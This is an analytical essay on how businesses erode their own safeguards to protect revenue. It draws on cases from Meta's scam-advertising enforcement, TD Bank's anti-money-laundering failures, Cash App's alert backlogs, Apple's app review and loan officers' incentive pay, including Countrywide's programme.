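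For an honest business under suspicion, a higher price is much better than a ban. If Stone's account of the tests is right, penalty bids also reduced scams and cost Meta a little money. But Meta keeps the extra payments, and victims get none of them. Each scam advert that still wins an auction earns Meta more than before, so Meta would lose more by banning the advertiser.

### More strikes for bigger spenders

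The fear of banning honest businesses doesn't fully explain how Meta treated its largest customers. According to the documents, Meta would block a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud only after flagging it at least eight times. Some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Reuters reports no specific reply from Meta on this point.

This may have an innocent explanation, since a company that runs a million adverts will collect more mistaken strikes than one that runs twenty. A fair rule would therefore look at the rate of strikes rather than the number. But that would not excuse Meta's treatment of Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's adverts broke the rules on deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.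 Reporters looking for the company's headquarters found that the address did not exist.

The formula can explain why a company might be lenient with big spenders, since blocking one loses more revenue. But a big fraudulent advertiser usually also harms more people. If Meta had to pay for that harm, L would grow along with G and the threshold would stay about the same. Leniency towards big spenders makes financial sense mainly when somebody else pays for the harm.

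### The revenue guardrail

Meta also limited how much its safeguards could cost in total. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting questionable advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of company revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and noted that the limit covered honest adverts blocked by mistake as well as scams. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

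If it did work as a limit, it was tight, at about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam adverts with the most legal risk. Mistakes would have used up part of that 4%.

A limit on lost revenue also makes the safeguard weaker when there is more fraud to stop. If the number of scammers doubles, a company with a fixed threshold for bans will ban about twice as many, but a company with this limit has to stop at the same amount of lost revenue, so it lets a larger share of the scammers stay.

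Meta planned to reduce its income from banned adverts gradually. It had estimated that adverts for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue in 2024, or about $16 billion. In October 2024 executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with what they called a moderate approach that focused on countries where regulators seemed likely to act soon. They then decided to cut the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

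Meta's revenue grew from $164.5 billion in 2024 to nearly $201 billion in 2025, so these cuts were proportionally smaller in dollars than as a share of revenue. At those totals, a fall from 10.1% to 7.3% of revenue reduces the share by 28% but the dollar amount by only about 12%, from $16.6 billion to $14.7 billion.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate adverts. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give one. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months. That is encouraging if users remained as willing to report scams, but they may have been discouraged by the response. An internal document from 2023 estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged users.

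### The China team

The clearest case of erosion in the documents concerns adverts from China. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these companies grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of the 2024 revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned adverts.

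Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and the share from banned adverts fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Then, according to a document from late 2024, the team was "asked to pause" because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

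Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. According to Stone, Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone said that Meta reimposed the freeze on new agencies in late 2024. By then the newly approved agencies were bringing in $240 million a year, half of it from adverts that broke the rules.

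The banned share fell when Meta tightened its safeguards and rose within months of Meta loosening them, which suggests that the safeguards were working. A fall alone could have meant that scammers left for other reasons, so this is better evidence than most leaked material offers. However, Meta's own staff did the counting, and scammers may also have found new ways around the remaining checks.

The crackdown was expensive. Ten percentage points of Meta's China revenue is about $1.8 billion a year at 2024 levels, or 1.1% of the company's total revenue. That share is roughly seven times what the guardrail later allowed, although honest advertisers may have replaced some of the lost revenue.

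In February 2025, managers dropped the goal of making Chinese adverts as clean as those from other countries and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm". Stone said the decision was part of an effort to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

Meta also gave special treatment to its main Chinese partners, 11 large agencies that sell its adverts for a commission of about 10%. When automated systems flagged an ordinary advertiser's advert, Meta often took it down at once. An advert from one of these agencies stayed up until an employee reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta called this "mistake prevention". It protects honest advertisers from the software's errors, but according to one document, the delay also gave scammers enough time "to accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

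Horwitz tested the arrangement for Reuters. He told smaller agencies that he wanted to run banned adverts, then bought access to partner accounts through them. In his adverts, he asked whether people would like to earn 10% a week. The adverts ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users. Meta said it was reviewing its partner programme and would investigate how companies outside China had got access to the accounts.

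In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for just $2.8 million, but wanted to check first that the growth staff would not object. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

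### Where the lawsuits stand

Lawsuits could raise L by making Meta pay for its users' losses. Private suits have mostly failed so far, often because of Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what others publish on them. In June 2026 a federal judge in Baltimore relied on Section 230 to dismiss a suit over fraudulent property adverts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

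Some plaintiffs have tried to get round Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the adverts. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) compares two cases about schemes in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares to the victims. The same judge ruled on both in March 2026. He dismissed *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs objected to the way Meta's algorithms spread the adverts, but let *Bouck* continue because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false text and images.

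In June he dismissed *Bouck* too. He reasoned that if Meta's own false statements had led people to buy shares, the case was really about securities fraud, and federal law bars people from bringing such suits under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. Investors in those cases had lost nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

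Other cases have survived. In 2024 a judge refused to dismiss a suit by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose likeness scammers had used in cryptocurrency adverts. American Banker reports that the case has reached discovery, when each side has to hand over documents. Facebook users who lost money to fake adverts base their suit on Meta's terms of service, which promise "appropriate action" against harmful content. Meta told a federal appeals court in September 2026 that this promise does not oblige it to achieve "the impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

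Three governments have sued under consumer protection laws: the US Virgin Islands in December 2025, Santa Clara County in May 2026 and Rhode Island in October 2026. The Consumer Federation of America also sued in Washington, DC, in April 2026. These suits rely heavily on the documents Reuters described, so they repeat the leaked figures without independently confirming them.

Rhode Island wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the scam adverts and a court-appointed monitor. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). The day before Rhode Island sued, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay that state $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data. That case was not about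 scam adverts, but the sum is 25 times the largest penalty for scam adverts that Meta expected in its internal document.

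## Checks that did not grow with the business

Some safeguards need people every day, and more people as the business grows, unlike a blocking threshold, which a company can set once and leave alone. Banks and payment apps employ analysts to investigate suspicious payments, and app stores employ people to review apps. If the work grows but the staff does not, cases wait longer or get less attention, unless the company finds a way to open fewer of them.

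### How a backlog builds up

The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2024, describes how banks watch for money laundering. Software checks payments against a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. One rule might cover businesses that deposit unusually large amounts of cash. When a payment fits a rule, the software raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether the activity is suspicious. If it is, the bank must file a report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, and may also investigate further or close the account. The customer can usually keep using the account until someone reads the alert.

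A hypothetical payment company's software raises 10,000 alerts a month, and its analysts can review 10,500. Alerts grow by 3% a month, along with the business, and the company hires nobody.

| Month | New alerts that month | Alert backlog | Time needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11,900 | 3,800 | 11 days |
| 12 | 14,300 | 20,400 | 1.9 months |
| 18 | 17,000 | 52,400 | 5.0 months |
| 24 | 20,300 | 102,800 | 9.8 months |

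Over two years, the number of new alerts doubles and the wait grows from nothing to almost ten months. Doubling the staff at that point would only stop the backlog from growing. To clear it within a year, the company would need about 2.75 times its original staff, even if the number of new alerts stopped rising.

The company can shorten the queue more cheaply by switching off rules. If, at the end of the first year, it switches off a rule that produces a third of its alerts, new alerts fall to about 9,500 a month and the backlog starts to shrink. A manager who watches only the backlog will think things are improving, although customers are behaving as they did before. Similarly, if the company launches a new kind of payment and writes no rules for it, criminals' use of it adds no alerts to the queue.

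### TD Bank's flat budget

From 2014 to late 2022, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, added no monitoring rules and made no substantive changes to the settings of its existing rules. Its parent company expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy executives called the "flat cost paradigm".

TD spent less on preventing money laundering in the US in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Its US assets grew by 34% over the same period, according to Radical Compliance's *TD Bank*, so spending per dollar of assets fell by more than a quarter. In 2019 the executive in charge of anti-money-laundering work mentioned the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance in an email, yet the US budget stayed essentially flat. He and the bank's senior US official both took credit in their self-assessments for keeping to that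 budget.

A flat budget is a limit on costs rather than a growth target, and TD did not apply it only to the safeguard. But the limit affects departments differently. When a sales department does less work, revenue falls and somebody asks why, whereas a monitoring department that does less finds fewer problems, which can look like efficiency.

TD's software did not screen most of the bank's payments. From about 2011 it left out domestic automated transfers (which carry wages and bill payments), most cheques, and transfers between TD accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it screened only 8% of transactions by number, the figure often quoted, and about 26% by value. The unscreened remainder was 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. Most of that money was presumably legitimate. Prosecutors identified three laundering networks that moved about $671 million through the bank,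 but nobody knows what else passed unscreened.

### Decisions about single rules

In about 2011 TD switched off several rules in its monitoring software that flagged large cash deposits by businesses. It meant to recalibrate them and turn them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, a laundering network posing as a jewellery wholesaler deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account, and the software raised no alerts on it. One of the disabled rules would have raised about 161 alerts on that account and 271 on accounts belonging to another network.

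These numbers are unusually good evidence because outsiders can rarely tell what a missing safeguard would have caught. They don't prove that TD would have stopped the networks, since analysts might have ignored the alerts or taken months to read them. But this was erosion in the strict sense, and it lasted about eleven years.

TD began offering Zelle, the bank-owned payment network, to customers in April 2017 but screened none of the payments until March 2020. That August it added them to two rules written for wire transfers, which raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. TD capped Zelle payments at $10,000 per customer in any 30 days, so in practice they could hardly ever trigger the rules. In July 2021 executives told the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, that TD was monitoring Zelle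 with these rules. Later that year TD shelved a plan for suitable rules because managers did not see "an exposed risk or regulatory need".

The regulator had also told TD in 2015 to monitor high-risk customers more closely. TD began work on new rules but paused it in 2016 for lack of resources, then revived it briefly and paused it again in 2017, partly because of "cost". TD officials told the regulator in the 2017, 2018 and 2019 annual examinations that the rules were in development, but TD never introduced them.

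Almost all the changes TD did make were intended to reduce alerts and the cost of reviewing them. It removed at least nine rules. For payments involving high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Cutting alerts can be good practice. In 2019 a consultant told TD that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff struggled to focus on the riskiest customers. But a bank needs to know what suspicious activity it will miss when it cuts them.

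Banks can test whether a rule's threshold is too high by checking whether many payments just below it are suspicious. In February 2018 another US bank settled with prosecutors, partly because it had stopped doing these tests. TD's senior US official assured an internal committee that TD tested all its rules. But TD had effectively stopped testing by the beginning of 2018, and by the end of 2022 it had tested only one of about 40 rules.

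### Queues at TD's branches

Branch staff could report suspicious customers themselves, and some saw a lot of suspicious activity. Da Ying Sze laundered about $474 million through TD, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day. In February 2021, an employee who saw what his network was doing asked a colleague how it could not be money laundering, and the colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

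The team that read these reports was understaffed, partly because of the flat budget, and often had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager let the team tell branches that they didn't need to report certain customers again unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. It told several branches this about Sze's network. Some employees took it to mean that the bank was comfortable with what he was doing, so the shortage of reviewers at head office ended up discouraging branches from looking.

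TD was also slow to close accounts after deciding to do so. For much of the period, one employee handled the thousands of requests each year to close retail customers' accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, closing an account took nearly four months on average after the decision, and those customers moved another $5.16 billion in the meantime.

TD resisted stronger checks to avoid inconveniencing customers as well as to save money. In 2019 its analysts noticed groups of customers who paid money into US accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. The analysts recommended looking for corrupt employees and reconsidering the rules for opening accounts. TD dropped the proposed changes because they would need more staff and might harm the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

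TD's leaders had ample warning. In 2013 regulators fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to file timely reports on about $900 million of suspicious activity in a Ponzi scheme. They also told it to set up a procedure for adding rules as risks changed. Seven years later TD's internal auditors found that it still had no such procedure, and the bank's boards learned of this. Three outside consultants reported weaknesses between 2018 and 2021. In October 2021 a colleague answered "Easy target" when a technologist asked what criminals thought of the bank.

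### The cap on TD's growth

TD's US companies agreed to pay a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit $452 million. Legal Dive reports that regulators' penalties brought the total to $3.09 billion. The Comptroller's office also capped the assets of TD's US retail banks at $434 billion. The cap has no end date, and TD may have to shrink by up to 7% a year if it fails to comply, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*.

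Before 2024, TD increased its profit by keeping its compliance budget flat. Under the cap, poor monitoring prevents the US business from growing, so executives who want it to grow have a reason to pay for repairs. TD spent $507 million on these repairs in fiscal 2025 and expected to spend a similar amount in 2026, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*. That is a large sum for a bank that had postponed projects to save money, although much of it pays for overdue work.

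TD also made room under the cap by shrinking, a process described in part by American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. An asset cap mainly limits loans and investments, so it does not directly reduce the number of payments the bank has to monitor. Some legal scholars also worry that a cap without an end date gives regulators too much power. TD's cap was still in force in 2026, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*. In December of that year, TD still called the repairs "table stakes", according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

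### Cash App's growing queue

Cash App, a payment app owned by Block, had a backlog of unreviewed alerts that anyone inside the company could see. It grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' 2025 *Consent Order*. The regulator's findings are part of a settlement, so no court tested them.

The department said the increase happened because Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate and how many staff it would need, and because its new monitoring tools raised more alerts. The second reason is partly to Block's credit, since a company that never updated its rules, like TD, would have had a shorter queue but known less about its customers.

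Clearing the backlog might not have been expensive. If an analyst takes half an hour per alert and costs $50 an hour (both invented figures), reviewing 169,000 alerts would cost about $4.2 million and take 84,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for 47 people. But a fast-growing company has to recruit and train those people before it needs them, based on a forecast that may be wrong.

The delays continued after 2020. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days after an alert to begin an investigation and 129 days to file a report. Some reports took more than a year. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it.

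Weak identity checks made more work for the analysts. Customers could open "restricted" accounts without passing the full check. Block limited how much money each account could move, normally to $1,000 in 30 days, but people could get around this by opening more accounts with different cards or bank details. They could also reuse a banned customer's phone number or device. One report to the authorities covered 91 people with 16,811 accounts and $1.6 million. That is about $95 per account, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop them.

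In another case, some 25 to 30 people in a Russian criminal network opened 8,359 accounts using false information and automatically generated email addresses and phone numbers. On a chart of new accounts, these accounts would have looked like new customers. Block itself discovered the network in 2022, then closed the accounts, reported them and added new controls. The department acknowledged that Block acted immediately, but said the case showed how weak its sign-up checks had been.

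Block paid New York a $40 million penalty. Cash App earned about $4 billion in gross profit in 2023, so the penalty equaled about four days of that profit.

### Complaints that Block cleared without investigating

Customers who reported stolen money could also face long waits. US rules generally give a payment company ten business days to investigate an unauthorised transfer. If it needs longer, it usually has to credit the customer the disputed money in the meantime. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), Block often failed to do either. Block agreed to the order "without admitting or denying" the findings.

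Block sometimes told customers to take their complaint to the merchant, their bank or the police. It also sent bulk messages asking people with old cases whether their problem was still unresolved, though nobody at Block had tried to resolve it. Sending the message removed the case from the queue, and the customer had to write again to put it back. Block took longer than ten business days on at least 153,866 claims about Cash App's payment card and did not provide the temporary credit.

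Block also challenged at least 75% of chargebacks on payments between users without checking whether the payment was unauthorised. If the customer's bank persisted, Block nearly always gave in. But persisting takes time and money, and some banks did not bother. Between 2019 and 2022 Block kept the money in 25% to 36% of cases. Customers and other companies therefore bore some of the losses, which made it cheaper for Block to leave claims uninvestigated.

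Complaints are also one of the few ways a company learns about fraud that its software missed. If staff close complaints unread, or ignore them as Meta did with most valid user reports of scam messages, the company loses that information.

### Apple's promise of fast reviews

Apple's reviewers check apps and updates before they appear in the App Store. Much of what outsiders know about their work comes from a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, which challenged Apple's control over the store. *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (United States District Court, Northern District of California, 2021) lists 500 human reviewers. The judge found that Apple had been slow to hire more or to adopt software that could make reviews faster and more accurate.

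Trystan Kosmynka, the head of app review, confirmed at the trial that the store received about 5 million submissions a year, according to Cult of Mac. That is 10,000 per reviewer. A reviewer working 225 eight-hour days a year would have to handle about 44 a day, at just under 11 minutes each. This is only an average, and a small update may need much less time than a new app. About 60% of reviews were for updates, according to AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display*.

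Apple promised to complete half of all reviews within 24 hours and 90% within 48 hours, and it claimed to complete 96% within 24 hours. A company that keeps such a promise will not build up a backlog like Cash App's. But if submissions double while staff and tools stay the same, reviewers can keep the promise only by halving the time they spend on each app. The hurried reviews may go unnoticed, although developers would notice a delay at once.

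Some developers wanted reviews to be faster still. In February 2018 Apple asked Epic what it would take to make the mobile version of Fortnite temporarily exclusive to Apple devices. Epic answered "2-hour App Review", according to an email forwarded to Kosmynka. Epic had to update the game on every device at once, and Sony and Microsoft had guaranteed reviews within two to four hours. Kosmynka replied that a quick review would not solve Epic's problem, because an approved update could take several more hours to reach customers.

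Eric Friedman, who ran an anti-fraud engineering unit at Apple, compared the App Store's defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". He said the review process was more like the woman who greets passengers at a Hawaiian airport than a drug-sniffing dog. Epic chose these remarks from internal documents to support its case, and 9to5Mac points out that Friedman may have meant only the automatic checks.

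The judge was more favourable, finding that human reviewers play a meaningful role in stopping apps that trick people, because they can check that an app matches its description and does not ask for more access than it needs. A noughts-and-crosses game, for example, has no obvious use for health data. But reviewers had little defence against apps that change their behaviour after approval. Epic had shown that some scams got through, but not how many there would be without any review.

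Apple's former head of review put the error rate at around 15% in 2015, which the judge called relatively small. At 5 million submissions a year, the same rate would mean 750,000 mistakes. The ruling does not separate harmful apps Apple approved from good ones it rejected, so the figure is a poor measure of how well users were protected. When Apple argued that thorough review might not scale to apps sold outside its store, the judge replied that the problem appeared to be how much Apple chose to spend and how many reviewers it could find, rather than scale.

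### What Apple's rejection figures leave out

Apple reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 (Apple, 2025) and 9,100,620 in 2025, an increase of about 18%. In *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), Apple attributes a surge in submissions to AI coding tools and says that review has "seamlessly scaled". This may be true, since Apple also uses AI to help its reviewers. If it still had 500 reviewers and they worked as in the earlier estimate, each submission would get about six minutes, but Apple does not say how many reviewers it has now.

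Apple rejected 2,093,244 submissions in 2025, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Kosmynka gave a figure of about 40% for 2020 at the trial. The fall could mean that developers submit better apps or that reviewers have become more lenient, or Apple may have changed how it counts. Most rejections also have little to do with dangerous apps. About 65% cited performance rules, and only 7% cited safety rules. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected, but it does not say how many developers had fixed a real fault and how many had done nothing wrong.

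As the judge noted in 2021, a rejection rate does not measure the error rate. The number of apps Apple removes is a closer measure of how many harmful apps passed review. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a calculator, and were then altered to commit fraud. But that number could rise either because more fraudulent apps are getting in or because Apple is finding more of them. To estimate how many remain, Apple could have its best reviewers re-examine a random sample of approved apps at length. It may already do this privately, but neither of its reports on 2025 includes such an estimate.

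## Sales pay and loans sold on to others

A company can hire enough reviewers and still weaken a safeguard by how it pays them. Economists have studied loan officers most closely, because many loan officers both find borrowers and judge whether they will repay. Their employer can count new loans every month, but it learns about careless judgements much later, when borrowers default.

### Paying for one task out of two

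Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only part of the job. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measured. Under such a bonus, teachers lose money for each hour they spend on creative thinking instead of tested skills, even though creative thinking is no harder to teach than before.

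Suppose a loan officer called Maria works 40 hours a week, and one in five of her applicants would default. The bank earns $2,000 on a good loan and loses $20,000 on a bad one. All the numbers in this example are invented. On a fixed salary, Maria splits her time evenly between selling loans and screening applicants. Then the bank offers her $200 for every loan she makes.

| | Fixed salary | $200 per loan |
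|---|---|---|
| Hours selling | 20 | 30 |
| Hours screening | 20 | 10 |
| Applicants | 10 | 15 |
| Bad applicants | 2 | 3 |
| Bad applicants she turns away | 2 | 1 |
| Loans made | 8 | 14 |
| Loans that default | 0 | 2 |
| Bank's profit before her pay | $16,000 | –$16,000 |

Maria earns a weekly bonus of $2,800 instead of the $1,600 she would have earned by screening carefully. Her manager sees lending rise by 75% right away but doesn't find out about the defaults until the following year.

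Leaving out a term for measurement error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus comes to:

bonus = S − kQ

Here S is the value to the bank of a little more selling, Q is the value of the same amount of extra screening, and k is how much screening each unit of selling displaces. If an extra hour of selling is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of screening worth $300 an hour, S – kQ is –$50, so the bank should pay no sales bonus. This holds even if the bank can count sales perfectly. It depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, which is plausible for many professionals but not for everyone.

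Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended splitting the job so that one employee gets strong incentives for the tasks that are easy to measure, while another does the rest for something closer to a salary. Lenders that employ separate underwriters, who check applications but do not sell loans, already work roughly this way.

### A bank that switched to sales pay

In 2005 one of the largest commercial banks in the United States put about half of its small-business loan officers in New England on sales pay. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compares these officers with their colleagues, using more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005. The bank had two personnel computer systems because of a merger, and it chose the officers whose records were in one of them. The choice was not random, but the two groups had received similar applications and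 made similar loans the year before the change.

The bank cut the chosen officers' salaries by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of their decisions. Officers qualified only if a later review found no more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. Managers hoped the officers would go out and find new customers.

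Agarwal and Ben-David found that applications were no more numerous and no better after loan officers moved to sales pay. The officers approved more of them, making 31% more loans, and increased the average loan by 15%. About 17% of the loans they approved were larger than the customer had requested, compared with 3.5% for officers on salaries. Defaults within a year rose by 24%. In the raw figures, 5.2% of their loans defaulted, compared with 4.2% for salaried officers.

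The extra loans were probably much riskier than average. If 1,000 loans at a 4.2% default rate become 1,310 loans at 5.2%, defaults rise from 42 to 68. That is 26 more defaults for 310 more loans, a rate of about 8%. But some of those defaults may have come from lending too much to customers who would have got a smaller loan anyway.

On paper, the approved borrowers looked as good as ever. But the officers had stopped using "soft" information, such as the impression an owner makes in an interview. Officers on sales pay gave outside credit scores nearly twice as much weight as before, and their own risk ratings about a third as much. This may be why the 5% rule did so little, since a reviewer reading the files would have found good credit scores. The bank's statistical model also stopped predicting defaults on these loans, partly because many were larger than the loans used to build it.

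The bank kept all of these loans, so it bore the losses from defaults itself. Its risk staff had followed the trial every month, and early in 2006 they recommended ending it. Management put everyone back on salaries.

### Pay that depends on repayment

If Maria earned $200 for each loan that was repaid and lost $1,000 for each default, careful screening would still earn her $1,600, while hurried screening would earn only $400. Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested this kind of pay in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*. Experienced loan officers from Indian banks made 14,675 decisions on real past applications without knowing how the loans had turned out, which the researchers did know.

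J-PAL's *Performance Incentives for Commercial Bank Loan Officers to Improve Effort on Risk-Assessment* describes how loan officers were randomly assigned to one of three pay schemes. One paid them for every loan they approved, whether or not it later defaulted. Another, the baseline, paid them only for approved loans that did not default. The strictest also charged them for defaults.

Officers under the strictest scheme studied applications more thoroughly and approved slightly fewer. Profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the typical loan size. When the researchers paid officers for every approval, they were 8 percentage points more likely to approve an application than under the baseline, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the typical loan size. The officers still turned some applicants down, perhaps to protect their professional reputations.

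These officers did no selling, so the bonus could not have taken time away from their screening as it did from Maria's. It changed their judgement, or at least what they wrote down. Officers paid for every approval gave applicants better risk ratings, by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the loan's actual quality. Cole and colleagues point out that a lender with such a scheme could hold worse loans while its own ratings made them look safer. A risk team that relies on those ratings would get no warning that the loans had become worse.

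Real lenders would find it hard to copy the strictest scheme. Defaults take a long time to appear, and in the experiment, delaying payment by only three months reduced officers' screening effort by 5% to 14%. A borrower may default through bad luck, and no loan officer could repay a large loss. The experiment may also leave out some of the reasons officers are careful in a real job, such as the risk of missing a promotion after a run of bad loans.

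### Borrowers at 619 and 621

The New England bank owned the loans, so it had a reason to end its trial. Many mortgage lenders in the 2000s sold their loans soon after making them, often to firms that pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors shares of the payments, a practice called securitisation. In the threshold formula, securitisation reduces the lender's loss from admitting a bad customer.

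It is hard to show that this made lenders careless, because the loans they sold may have differed from the ones they kept. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared nearly identical borrowers. They argued that investors followed a rule of thumb and bought loans more readily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly a better risk than one with 619, so if lenders checked both equally, both should default at about the same rate.

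Among subprime loans with little documentation, borrowers just above the cutoff defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below. This gap appeared only in loans where a lender's own enquiries could have made a difference. Keys and his co-authors concluded that lenders checked less carefully when they expected to sell the loans easily.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, gave another explanation for the higher default rate just above 620. A careful check takes time, so a lender may reserve it for applicants with low scores. If it carefully checks everyone at 619 but approves everyone at 621 without doing so, borrowers at 621 will default more often than those at 619, even if the lender keeps every loan. They traced the cutoff to guidelines that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had written for lenders. In the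 1990s the two companies had published research linking about half of all defaults to scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*.

The share of loans sold should jump at a credit score of 620 if the rule came from investors, but not under the other explanation. Bubb and Kaufman found that lenders changed how they screened borrowers at such cutoffs, even though the chance of selling the loan stayed the same.

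According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and his co-authors replied that this test mixed two markets by combining loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private securitisers, and that the rule of thumb applied only to loans with little documentation. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) still maintained that easier and faster sales had affected screening in the subprime market for such loans.

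Both sides accept that lenders screened borrowers less carefully above the cutoff and that more of those borrowers defaulted. The cutoff is therefore good evidence that screening works, but much weaker evidence about why lenders screened less. Bubb and Kaufman's objection would hold even if selling loans does make lenders careless.

### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

Countrywide paid staff for sales and sold the loans on to others. In 2007, after the subprime market collapsed, it switched its subprime lending division to making safer loans to sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The buyers could not examine every mortgage, so they relied on Countrywide's contractual promise that each was of "investment quality", meaning roughly that the borrower could be expected to repay.

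The fullest account of what followed is *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (Bharara, Armand and colleagues, 2015), in which the government's lawyers defend a verdict against Countrywide. It is one side's argument, but it cites the trial evidence throughout. Under the old procedure, a clerk typed a borrower's details into an automated system. If the system accepted the loan, an underwriter checked the clerk's entries and made sure the borrower had met any outstanding conditions.

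From August 2007, Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane programme, which staff called the Hustle, removed the underwriter from these loans. The clerk who had entered the data now also verified it, cleared the conditions and approved the loan. One of the programme's principles was "Loans Move Forward, Never Backward". Countrywide suspended the usual training requirements, and some clerks who had not completed basic underwriter training began assessing whether borrowers' stated incomes were plausible.

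At the same time, Countrywide stopped docking clerks' pay for poor-quality work. Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, suspended that penalty, and the division introduced bonuses for speed and for the number of loans funded. The target was 30 loans per clerk per month. Later the division lowered base pay, which made clerks more dependent on the bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom had recommended separating measured work from unmeasured work, but Countrywide gave both to the same clerks and paid bonuses only for the measured work.

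The programme began as a pilot that, according to the government, tested only speed and funding. Countrywide expanded it even though quality reports classed 41% of the pilot loans as high risk. By the autumn the high-risk share was over 80%, and staff were correcting only 5% of the errors before the loans went out.

In late November, with the division short of its sales targets, Mairone also ended the mandatory checklists and on-site coaching. She had quality reports sent only to her, so clerks no longer heard about their own mistakes. The following March, the division's president complained that staff were not fighting hard enough against auditors' findings of serious defects, and the division offered rewards for getting findings overturned. Countrywide closed the programme in May 2008, after selling at least 28,882 of its loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

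### How bad the loans were

The government's experts judged about 43% of a random sample of the loans materially defective. Countrywide's own auditors found serious defects in roughly 30% of the division's loans in the first quarter of 2008, a figure that covers some loans made outside the programme. That was more than twice the rate in other Countrywide divisions, and an internal review identified the programme's practices as the "root cause".

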